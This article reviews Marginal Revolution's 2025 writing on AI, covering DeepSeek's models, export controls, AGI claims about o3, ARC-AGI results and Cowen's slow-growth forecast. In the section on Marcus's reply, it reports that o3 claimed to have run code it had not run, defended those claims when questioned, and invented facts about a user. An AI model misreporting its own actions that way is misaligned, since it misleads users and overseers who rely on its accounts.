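# Marginal Revolution on AI in 2025: DeepSeek, reasoning models and AI 2027

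## What is Marginal Revolution, and what did it say about DeepSeek and the Paris summit?

Marginal Revolution is a blog about economics and whatever else interests its two authors, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, who both teach at George Mason University in Virginia. They started it in August 2003 and have posted daily since. Many posts are just a few links with a sentence or two of comment. Cowen publishes much of his longer writing in a column, now for The Free Press and previously for Bloomberg and the New York Times, and excerpts it on the blog. The Economist's *Tyler Cowen, the man who wants to know everything* (2025) repeats the pair's joke that Tabarrok writes the posts that make readers furious and Cowen writes the ones that mystify them.

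Cowen's following in the technology industry predates the current AI models. In 2011 he argued in *The Great Stagnation* that American growth had been weak since the oil shock of 1973 and that only new technology would revive it. The message was popular in Silicon Valley, and Cowen began to spend time there. He started a podcast whose guests include founders, and later set up a grant programme for talented young people. According to The Economist, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel have all backed his grant-making, and his readers in early 2025 included staff of DOGE, Musk's government cost-cutting office.

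A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an early example. A company that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download those numbers and run the model.

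AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition. It usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and Cowen applied the term to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Few people outside the industry knew the term. TBPN's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a summary of an interview from that month, reports that he tried it on five well-known people at a New York event and none of them recognized it. Take-off is the period in which AI's effects grow from modest to very large. The word can refer to what models can do or to economic growth, and Cowen expected growth to lag far behind capabilities.

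### DeepSeek's two models

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that came out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Both came with open weights.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its network contains many sub-networks, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, so processing a token takes about as much computing as it would in a much smaller model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, rates V3 on par with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time.

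The training cost, about $5.6 million, caught the world's attention. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips, and *LLMs4All* describes 2,048 of these chips running for 55 days. The cost works out to $2 per chip-hour, which is a rental price, so the figure covers only the computing for one successful training run. It leaves out the purchase of the chips, the staff, the experiments that led to the design, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. It is therefore not comparable to the whole budget of an American laboratory.

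DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model wrote several attempts at each problem. Attempts that reached the right answer earned a higher reward, and training adjusted the model's weights to produce more text like them. In the first version of the experiment, the model had no worked solutions to copy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, says that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning to people, breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth until something works. For the released version, DeepSeek added some written examples and further rounds of training, partly to make the reasoning readable. The released R1 was roughly as good as o1.

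Marginal Revolution's *DeepThink from DeepSeek* (2025), a post of a few lines about R1, recommends the model as "amazing, free and open source". It cautions that the model's running cost was hard to measure, though almost certainly far below that of its main rivals. It also calls the release "A big day, most of all for Africa", presumably because a free model matters most to people who cannot pay for an American one.

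If investors were reacting to DeepSeek, they took a week to do so. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, which Prospect (2025) calls a record for any publicly traded American company. The usual explanation was that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them. Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* disputes the connection, and the timing is odd, since V3 had been public for a month. The explanation was a bad forecast in any case, because demand for chips kept rising and Nvidia's revenue grew through 2025. Fortune (2025) pointed out on the day of the fall that cheaper AI could increase demand for chips, citing the economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw that people may use more of a resource once they can use it efficiently. Epoch AI, a research group, argued that better algorithms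 would raise spending on computing even as a share of GDP.

### Cowen on export controls

Cowen had already written about DeepSeek on 9 January, eleven days before R1's release, in Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek Shows Why Trump's Trade War Will Be Hard to Win* (2025). After using V3 for several days, he put it in the top tier, though below the best American models on difficult questions, and thought its significance had "as much to do with trade as with technology".

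Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Cowen granted that the policy had hampered China's use of these chips and that this benefited national security. But he said it had also "accelerated the development of effective AI systems" that can do without them. He left open whether the tradeoff would prove worthwhile.

Engineers who cannot buy more computing power plausibly look for ways to use less, and Brookings gives much the same account of what DeepSeek's engineers did. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with all the chips it wanted, but it may well have economised anyway, since cheaper training saves any company money. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design to Google's GShard in 2020 and to Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. American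 export controls constrained neither company.

V3 is also a weak test of the controls because it ran on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips to comply with the first version of the American rules. Washington did not restrict the H800 until late 2023. In a column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the controls had failed, since DeepSeek might still need the most powerful chips to make further advances and to scale up.

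According to TBPN's summary of the April interview, Cowen thought the controls were worth attempting despite their uncertain effect. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had warned that cutting China off from Taiwanese chips would remove one of its reasons not to invade the island. Cowen called this "not impossible" but was not persuaded. He also assumed that China would eventually make competitive chips of its own.

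The gap in quality between American and Chinese models has stayed small. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could code autonomously about as well as the best models of late 2024 (quoted in Gwern, 2025, *January 2025 News*). As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are still some months behind the strongest American models. The gap in hardware is wider, since American companies can buy Nvidia's best chips and Chinese companies legally cannot. Washington has loosened the rules somewhat, and since January 2026 it has considered export licences for some fairly advanced Nvidia chips case by case.

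China has worse chips but models that are nearly as good. That fits Cowen's column well, but it would also fit if Chinese engineers would have found these efficiencies anyway and the controls only limited their access to chips. In that case, the policy looks better than he suggested.

### Do Chinese models "think like Westerners"?

By April 2025 Cowen had turned from chips to AI's cultural influence. Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (2025) excerpts his Free Press column, in which he argues that the leading models all have "souls rooted in the ideals of Western civilization" because they learn mostly from Western text and their makers work in the Bay Area under American corporate habits. He argued that this was true of Chinese models too, because DeepSeek's had very probably been distilled from OpenAI's (trained on their outputs) and drew on largely Western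 data. Censorship on Taiwan and similar subjects, in his view, would not change how such a model reasons about everything else. He expected the thinking of Chinese firms, ministries and the Communist Party to gradually become more Western as they came to rely on these systems. He called this one of the biggest soft-power victories in history and said hardly anyone had noticed.

The sharpest reply came from an anonymous commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of April 14, 2025* (2025), a thread on the web forum The Motte. The commenter pointed out that DeepSeek's paper on V2, the predecessor of V3, reports about 12 per cent more Chinese tokens than English ones in the training text. If those were the only two languages, Chinese would make up some 53 per cent. DeepSeek did not publish the same ratio for V3, but "largely Western" looks doubtful. The commenter also thought distillation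 could explain little of R1, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps, so there was nothing to copy.

The commenter then asked V3 in four languages who owns Crimea. In English, the model set out the competing perspectives. In Russian, it called Crimea an inalienable part of Russia and cited the 2014 referendum. In Ukrainian, it called the annexation illegal and closed with a patriotic slogan. In Chinese, it assigned Crimea to Ukraine in the style of a foreign-ministry statement. One question with one answer per language is weak evidence, and Crimea is the sort of topic on which national sources differ most. But the test challenges the central part of Cowen's argument, his prediction about Chinese officials and companies. They will mostly ask their questions in Chinese, so an American who tests the model in English learns little about what they will read.

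Cowen could answer that he meant ideas about what counts as a good argument or a hard question, which go deeper than opinions about territory. That claim is difficult to test. He says that a model that adopts a Buddhist persona on request is still being Western, because treating a religion as something to choose from a list of options is Western. By that reasoning, it is hard to see what a non-Western answer would look like.

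Others think the influence runs the other way. The R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 2* holds that R1 reflects Chinese values and that its makers built the censorship in. Chinese law has required since 2023 that generative AI "uphold core socialist values", and ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* finds that this has not put foreign users off. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that people across Africa use DeepSeek and a handful of other Chinese models far more than American ones, and worries about whose account of Tiananmen Square they will get. The blog's January remark about Africa was a good guess, but it is hard to reconcile with an American soft-power victory. So is Cowen's own *China's Technology Is Now Cool Among American Youth* (2025),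 a Bloomberg column of 30 January in which he reported that many young Americans found DeepSeek "downright cool". A model may carry American habits of argument and still win admirers for China, but Cowen's April column considers only the first effect.

### Tabarrok on Sputnik and zero-sum thinking

Many commentators had called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in October 1957. In July 2025 Tabarrok asked why the two responses had been so different in a Marginal Revolution post, *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*. He noted that after Sputnik the National Science Foundation's budget tripled within a year, Congress paid for new student loans and fellowships, and the government created NASA and the research agency ARPA in 1958. He described the response to DeepSeek as "anxiety and retreat", citing the Trump administration's proposals to cut the National Science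 Foundation by 56 per cent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 per cent, and a rise in tariffs to levels last seen in the Great Depression.

Tabarrok invited explanations from readers and discussed them in a second post, Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. Deep Seek Moment: The Answers* (2025). Some readers thought DeepSeek unimpressive, and he replied that it was only a symbol of China's broader rise. Others said that Americans had seen the Soviet Union as a threat to their existence but do not see China that way. Tabarrok doubted that a greater threat would bring more science funding or looser immigration rules, and expected even more tariffs instead. He thought an older electorate and a tighter federal budget explained a little, but not enough.

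Tabarrok's own answer was zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only at another's expense. Someone who believes this sees a foreign exporter's profit as an American loss and a university grant as a gift to the elite. Tabarrok cited survey research by Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and Stantcheva, who found that this outlook has spread in the United States and is correlated with particular policy views. He added that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because people who think total wealth is fixed vote for policies that stop it from growing.

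Acemoglu had made a similar criticism, calling America's approach to China zero-sum and ill advised. The weak point in Tabarrok's argument is the comparison to Sputnik. *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (Malik, 2025) had rejected that comparison in February as a sign of American neuroses more than a description of DeepSeek. And if DeepSeek is only a symbol of China's rise, as Tabarrok says, the cuts and tariffs were not a response to any particular event. They had domestic causes and might well have come without R1. In AI itself, where Americans were plainly responding to Chinese AI, they spent more. Tabarrok partly concedes this when he notes that the big technology companies' research budgets, at over $200 billion a year, exceed the federal government's.

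The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a different explanation of the same contrast. It argues that if Americans really believed China threatened their existence, they would have acted like it, and since they have not, the contest is probably about status. Tabarrok dismissed a similar explanation, but he was guessing about what Americans would do under a greater threat. The survey evidence shows that zero-sum beliefs and restrictive policies go together, but it cannot show that a frightened country would restrict more.

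### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, after R1 and before these arguments. It followed the AI safety summit that Britain held in 2023. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Adamson and Madhani (2025) report his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, which they took as a rebuke to Europe. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, while China, India and France signed.

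Vance was less isolated than the signatures suggest. President Macron announced a large investment in AI infrastructure at the summit and declared France "back in the AI race". Hendrix (2025) judged in *Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit* that governments in general were moving away from restriction. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI were dismayed. The AI researcher Rob Miles, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, found it depressing that a government had at last taken the right approach to a new technology, but that the technology was almost the only one for which that approach was terrible.

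Marginal Revolution does not appear to have published a post specifically about the summit. The Free Press, which carries Cowen's column, praised Vance's speech in its morning news digest, but that is not evidence of Cowen's own view of the speech.

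## Why did Cowen call o3 AGI, and how well has the claim held up?

Cowen admired reasoning models well before o3. OpenAI's launch material for o1 in September 2024 quoted him saying that, as far as he could tell, the model had a good answer to any economics question. He then challenged his readers to stump it. A post on Econlib, another economics site, offered a question that a smaller OpenAI model kept getting wrong despite repeated hints, but several readers pointed out that o1 got it right.

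In February 2025, Cowen wrote about two newer products. Marginal Revolution's *o1 pro* (2025) covers a version of o1 that took longer over each answer and cost $200 a month. Cowen used it many times a day and said he had to get "very artificial" to find an economics question it could not answer. He thought it would beat him and all his readers in an economics test, and that only a fairly small number of people could give him better answers. He also said it hallucinated (made things up) far less than other language models. He added that people who had not used it should expect others to discount their complaints about AI "rather severely". The Econlib episode gives him some support, since the complaint there was about a weaker model.

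The other product was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool built on an early version of o3 that searches the web and writes a report. Marginal Revolution's *Deep Research* (2025) says Cowen had it write several ten-page papers. He compared each to what a good PhD-level research assistant would produce in a week or two, though the tool took five or six minutes. One paper explained David Ricardo's theory of rent and its place in his wider theory of distribution. Cowen thought it was better than the other sources he found online and used it in his course on the history of economic thought. He saw no signs of originality, but he wrote that the tool "does not seem to make errors".

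Cowen knows the history of economics well, so his opinion of the Ricardo paper is some evidence of its quality. But the test was favourable to a language model, which can draw on two centuries of economists' explanations of Ricardo.

### The posts of 16 and 17 April

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, and Cowen wrote the same day in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and said that AGI might be like pornography, in that he knew it when he saw it.

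Cowen also argues that AGI, "however you define it", is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. He expects securities prices not to move much, because investors already knew that AI was improving quickly. Neither claim depends on o3 being AGI or supports the idea that it is. A calm market would fit Cowen's view, but it would fit equally well if investors had seen only a good new model.

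He defended the verdict the next day in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), which says that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board". This time he suggested questions to ask it, such as why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones, or how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He said that human experts struggle to do as well, and that he had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market. He conceded that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, and said he did not mind if people preferred not to call it AGI.

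That concedes a lot about the label, though it leaves the comparison with people intact. His three questions show off what o3 could do, since each needs knowledge from several fields and a good answer would take a person days. But mistakes in the answers are hard to catch, because none of the questions has an answer key and a reader who doesn't already know the Burliuk market cannot easily tell a true explanation from a plausible but false one.

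### Marcus's reply and o3's inventions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied on 17 April in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Much of the piece is about Cowen's character, but Marcus also makes two substantial objections. He says that Cowen did not engage with any existing definition of AGI, the classic one being roughly a system that can do anything cognitive that a human can, and that Cowen did not explain what o3 could do that earlier models could not. The second objection is hard to answer because Cowen's February posts had already rated o1 pro above himself and his readers at economics, without calling it AGI.

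Marcus also had evidence that o3 was unreliable. Colin Fraser, another sceptic, tested it on adding integers and found that it got about 87 per cent of the sums right. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, reported that o3 described actions it had not taken, such as running code, and defended these claims when questioned. Zvi Mowshowitz collected similar complaints from users in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. One user, Peter Wildeford, thought o3 was smarter than any other model he had used, but in about ten hours of use he caught it inventing facts three times, and once it claimed in a draft email that he had done something he had never done.

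OpenAI also reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, its internal test of facts about people. The hallucination rate rose from 16 per cent to 33, while the share of questions answered correctly rose from 47 per cent to 59. OpenAI explained, in a passage Willison quotes, that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. Willison found the rise in hallucinations interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines.

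These errors matter more for Cowen's argument than for most uses of o3, because he asked it questions and judged it by how impressive the answers were. A model that produces more correct claims and more false ones will impress readers with both unless they check. Marcus recalls that Cowen once posted, and later deleted, a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up. If someone as well read as Cowen can miss a fake quotation, asking a model lots of questions is not a safe test.

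Marcus's explanation for the errors has held up less well. He holds that language models repeat their training data with small changes, so they do well on familiar problems and often fail on slightly altered ones. This fairly described some of o3's mistakes, but it looks wrong as a limit on what such models could become, because by late 2026 their successors handle unfamiliar puzzles better than most people do.

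### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, took a position between the two. *On Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2025) describes giving o3 a single vague request about a new mail-order cheese shop. In under two minutes, o3 wrote twenty slogans, chose the best, researched competitors online, drew up financial and marketing plans, designed a logo and built a mock website. This suggests an answer to Marcus's question about what had changed. Earlier models could answer questions, but o3 could also decide which tools to use and carry out a job with many steps.

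Mollick then gave o3 an altered riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate, that boy is my son"; the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version has no father, and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!" o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Some readers of Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, defended o3, and two admitted they had also taken the new wording for a typo.

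He concluded that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could count as "jagged AGI". He considered them superhuman at enough tasks to change how people work, but so uneven that it often took a human expert to know where to trust them. He said he really didn't know whether they were AGI without the adjective. His conclusion fits the evidence from April 2025 better than Cowen's verdict or Marcus's, partly because it keeps the term "AGI" but drops the requirement most people associate with it, that a general intelligence should not have such large gaps.

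### Which definition?

Cowen's April posts imply that a system is AGI if it can answer questions on a vast range of topics better than people can. According to TBPN's summary of a July interview, he said more explicitly that AGI had arrived under the "original definition", a system that passes the Turing test (people cannot tell its written conversation from a person's) and matches expert performance on intellectual tasks. This is probably not the original definition, since Marcus cites the people who coined the term and gives a broader one. Even by Cowen's version, o3 is a borderline case. It matched experts in range and speed, but it invented facts too often to meet the standard clients expect of an expert.

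Other definitions give a clearer answer. A commenter at One Useful Thing cited OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and said that no model had met it. The reply, apparently from Mollick, was that this is a very high bar. It is, and o3 did not come close to meeting it. The model could draft a business plan for a cheese shop but could not run the shop. A reader quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) said that reasoning is the easy part and controlling a body is the hard part. Another replied that office work does not need a body.

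The jobs definition also makes it hard to accept Cowen's remark that AGI is not much of a social event "however you define it". A machine that could do most paid work better than people might spread slowly, but it would be strange to call its arrival a minor event. The remark is much easier to accept if AGI means a system that answers questions very well.

New Savanna mentions a 2023 agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft also defined AGI financially, as a system that could produce $100 billion in profit. Perhaps the confusion over what AGI means is a reason to give up on the word. *AGI considered harmful*, an essay that cites Cowen's claim, compares asking when AGI arrives to asking when machines outperformed people at mechanical tasks, which has no single answer.

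### ARC-AGI-2 and the ability to learn

A third approach, used by the non-profit ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI tests are puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles need almost no outside knowledge, so training on large amounts of internet text should help little.

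ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, came out in March 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation tested each puzzle on two to ten members of the public, and at least two people solved each one without training. The average person got about 60 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), which appeared six days after Cowen's first post, gives o3 a score of 2.9 per cent. At its highest reasoning setting, o3 returned answers to only 15 of 120 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

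OpenAI's o3 scored 53 per cent on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1. A preview version had reached 88 per cent in December 2024, but that was a different model that used far more computing power, and OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

So o3 was not close to AGI under the learning definition. A test that ordinary people can do without preparation is good evidence about whether a system beats people "pretty much across the board", although Cowen had dismissed benchmarks in advance and could say that few people need to solve grid puzzles.

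Later models improved very quickly:

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the December score comes from ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition. Part of the rise may come from training for this particular test. François Chollet, who created the test, believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" in 2025 on training models specifically for ARC-AGI-2, according to a Fast Company article quoted by the forum poster Yuli Ban in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. The models learned from extra puzzles generated from the public examples, which Chollet calls "preemptive brute forcing". If he is right, Cowen had some reason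 to distrust benchmarks.

The later scores suggest that Cowen was right about the direction of progress, since models of broadly the same kind went from scoring almost nothing to nearly full marks in nineteen months. But they count against his claim that o3 itself was AGI. If every language model had kept failing, he could have argued that the puzzles suited human eyes and revealed little about intelligence. The later models' success shows that o3 lacked an ability that a language model could have. If those models needed special practice to succeed, that also counts against o3, because the people who solved the puzzles had none.

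### The claim since then

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a much stronger claim to being AGI than o3. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, puts the solver in a small game without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9 per cent when the model could keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and 62.7 per cent when it had only its own visible notes. When it kept its reasoning, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in a way the real world is not. Bauschard (2026) reached a similar judgement in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* using the jobs definition, because Astra had not been shown to be better than people at most economically valuable work.

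OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Cowen's post was just as informal, but he had no model to sell, and he made the claim seventeen months earlier about a much weaker system.

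Others have chosen dates in between. *AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, dates AGI to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that month. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison quoted in January, argued that nobody will ever know the exact date. For Sloan, the important word is "general", and language models are general, whereas earlier AI systems each had one purpose. Sloan's argument is probably the best one for Cowen's claim, though it would also apply to several models older than o3.

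In March 2026 Mollick suggested on X that people might retroactively agree with Cowen that o3 was AGI. He said this would end a tiresome argument and make clear that AGI alone does not guarantee transformation. This summary of his post relies on Blockchain.News' *AGI Debate Rekindled* (2026), an unreliable account that confuses o3 with GPT-3, a model from 2020. The suggestion is a sensible way to stop people arguing about a word. However, the lesson about transformation holds only for AGI like o3, which could answer almost any question but could not yet do most jobs unsupervised.

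## Why did Cowen expect AI to raise growth only gradually?

On 3 February, more than two months before he called o3 AGI, Cowen published *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), a Marginal Revolution post about take-off in economic growth. In it he explains why he expected AI to change the economy slowly. He ends by saying that none of his views come from pessimism about the models, and that he is about as optimistic about the technology as the people who work on it.

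He had made much of the case a month earlier on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Patel opened by asking why AI would not bring growth of 20 per cent or more. Cowen said he sided with the experts in each field. He trusted AI researchers on what strong AI could do, because he thought most economists were "out to lunch" about it. But he thought AI researchers were "basically totally wrong" about how new technologies spread, and he trusted the people who study that subject instead.

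### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen estimates that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point, a figure he calls "very much a guess". American growth has long averaged around 2 per cent, so he expects about 2.5 per cent. After 30 years, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year is 1.81 times its original size. At 2.5 per cent it is 2.10 times its original size, about 16 per cent larger than it would be at the slower rate.

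He told Patel that over 30 or 40 years this would "transform the entire world", though people would hardly notice it in any one year. A gain of 16 per cent seems small for such a transformation. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year gains that much in seven and a half years, so on these numbers AI would make people as prosperous in 2055 as they would otherwise have been in 2062. Cowen could answer that GDP leaves out much of the benefit of, say, a cure that arrives ten years early.

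TBPN's summary of his July 2025 interview gives the estimate as half a point per quarter, or about two points a year, which would make the economy nearly 80 per cent larger after 30 years. "Per quarter" is probably a slip, because the post, the podcast and reports of his talks in 2026 all give the figure per year.

### Cost disease and other bottlenecks

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described cost disease in the 1960s, using the performing arts as their example. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Mozart's day. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising, so concerts become relatively expensive. If people keep buying such services, sectors where productivity grows slowly take a growing share of spending. Cowen says that these sectors already make up a big part of American GDP, that government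 runs or subsidises many of them, and that they will not adopt AI quickly or use it well. He points to university faculty senates as an example.

For example, suppose half of all work becomes ten times as productive, the other half does not change, and the economy needs both in fixed proportion. Output that used to take 100 hours now takes 5 hours of the first kind of work and 50 of the second, so the same workforce can produce 100/55, or about 1.8, times as much. Even if the first kind took no time, output would only double. The 1.8 figure assumes that people can move into the second kind of work, which then takes up 91 per cent of working hours. If they cannot, output does not rise at all.

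But the example also suggests that cost disease alone cannot bring the estimate down to half a point. A 1.8-fold rise over 30 years adds about two points a year to growth. Cowen's 16 per cent would require the half of the economy that uses AI to become only about 38 per cent more productive over 30 years than it would have been without AI. That is very little for a technology he rates so highly, so his forecast must also depend heavily on slow adoption in the fast sectors.

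Patel objected that cost disease happens because workers are scarce. A barber's pay rises because the barber could work somewhere more productive. If AI can supply every barbershop with a thousand times as many workers, this mechanism seems to disappear. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general problem, in which a large increase in one input makes all the others more of a constraint. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) excerpts a later passage in which The Economist quotes him listing some of these constraints: energy, "human stupidity", regulation, data and sluggish institutions.

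His main example in the February post is drug development. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he argues, the Food and Drug Administration's approval rate becomes the limit. This is partly right, since clinical trials take years even for good ideas. But the agency has no fixed quota of approvals, and most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI picked better candidates, more drugs would pass without any change in the rules.

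Replying to the podcast, Zvi Mowshowitz called Cowen's reasoning the "lump of intelligence" fallacy, after the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. He argued that Cowen treats the demand for thinking as fixed, and so assumes that extra intelligence will soon be of little use. Mowshowitz accepted energy as a plausible bottleneck, but pointed out that the economy would have to grow a great deal before energy limited it.

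The charge is a little unfair, because Cowen claims only that returns to intelligence diminish, as they do for most inputs. He also has a good counterexample in sub-Saharan Africa, much of which lacks reliable clean water even though the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. The disagreement is over how many bottlenecks are like this one and how many could be solved with better ideas. Cowen did not offer a way to measure this.

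He was less convincing about population. Patel asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled overnight, and Cowen was not sure that growth would noticeably change. Yet he agreed that a world with a tenth of today's people could not sustain today's economy. He called this relationship "oddly asymmetric", because losing people can destroy an economy but adding more does not bring proportional gains. That may be true of companies, but his main support for applying it to the world economy was Renaissance Florence, a city of some 60,000 people that produced extraordinary art.

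### The O-ring model and the value of intelligence

Cowen's next argument, which he calls a more extreme form of the bottleneck argument, uses the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model. Kremer named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product requires several tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its value depends on all the qualities multiplied together. Cowen describes it as a model where the worst performer sets the overall level, like the weakest defender on a basketball team. He expects humans to be the worst performers soon enough, at least in the kinds of work where AI does best.

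Cowen's version is stricter than Kremer's. Suppose a job has two tasks, and a person does one of them with a quality of 0.8:

| Quality of the AI's task | Output if qualities multiply (Kremer) | Output if the worst performer sets the level (Cowen) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In both versions, the person's 0.8 caps output. But when the AI improves from 0.9 to 1.0, output rises by 11 per cent in Kremer's version and stays the same in Cowen's. Cowen needs his stricter version to support his claim that a much better model's extra intelligence will be "largely" wasted when it works with people.

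He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that more intelligence does not raise productivity dramatically. Patel raised an older post in which Cowen's co-author Tabarrok had argued that very intelligent workers are extremely scarce. Cowen disagreed, saying that great success takes a rare combination of strengths, of which IQ is only one. Patel answered that AI could also be conscientious and work around the clock. Wages are also an imperfect measure of productivity, since an inventor's pay leaves out most of an invention's value to everyone else.

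All of this assumes that a person still does part of the work. Once AI can do every task in a chain, human work no longer limits output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that an ordinary textbook growth model can then produce explosive growth, because capital replaces labour and labour stops holding growth back. Cowen says in his post that people will not get reliable answers about AI from such models. He compares AI to "some Star Trek technology" that has landed in the backyard, which people must learn to combine with everything else they do.

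Moll and Imas also doubt that a growth explosion is near. It would require fast automation across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on the automated goods instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials. Companies would need buyers and a reason to invest, cyberattacks would have to do little damage, and AI would have to speed up research. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but they consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline.

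Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose caution Cowen had cited to Patel, takes a similar view. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain whose weak links are the tasks that people still do. These tasks slow growth, perhaps for decades, but growth could pass 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. So economists who agree with Cowen about bottlenecks can still expect AI to add several times as much growth as he does. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

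### Slow diffusion and steady growth

Cowen argues from history that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years. According to Roots of Progress, electric motors took about fifty years after their invention to transform factory production, partly because owners had to rearrange their factories to benefit. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did. That seems right, since anyone with an internet connection can use it, but companies may still need years to reorganise their work around it.

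Cowen also points to how steady growth has been. North America has changed enormously since 1600, yet he counts few years in which growth was far from 2 per cent. His claim holds better for long averages than for single years, and Jones confirms that American GDP per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Cowen admits he cannot explain the pattern, and warns against confidence in any forecast far from 2 per cent until someone can.

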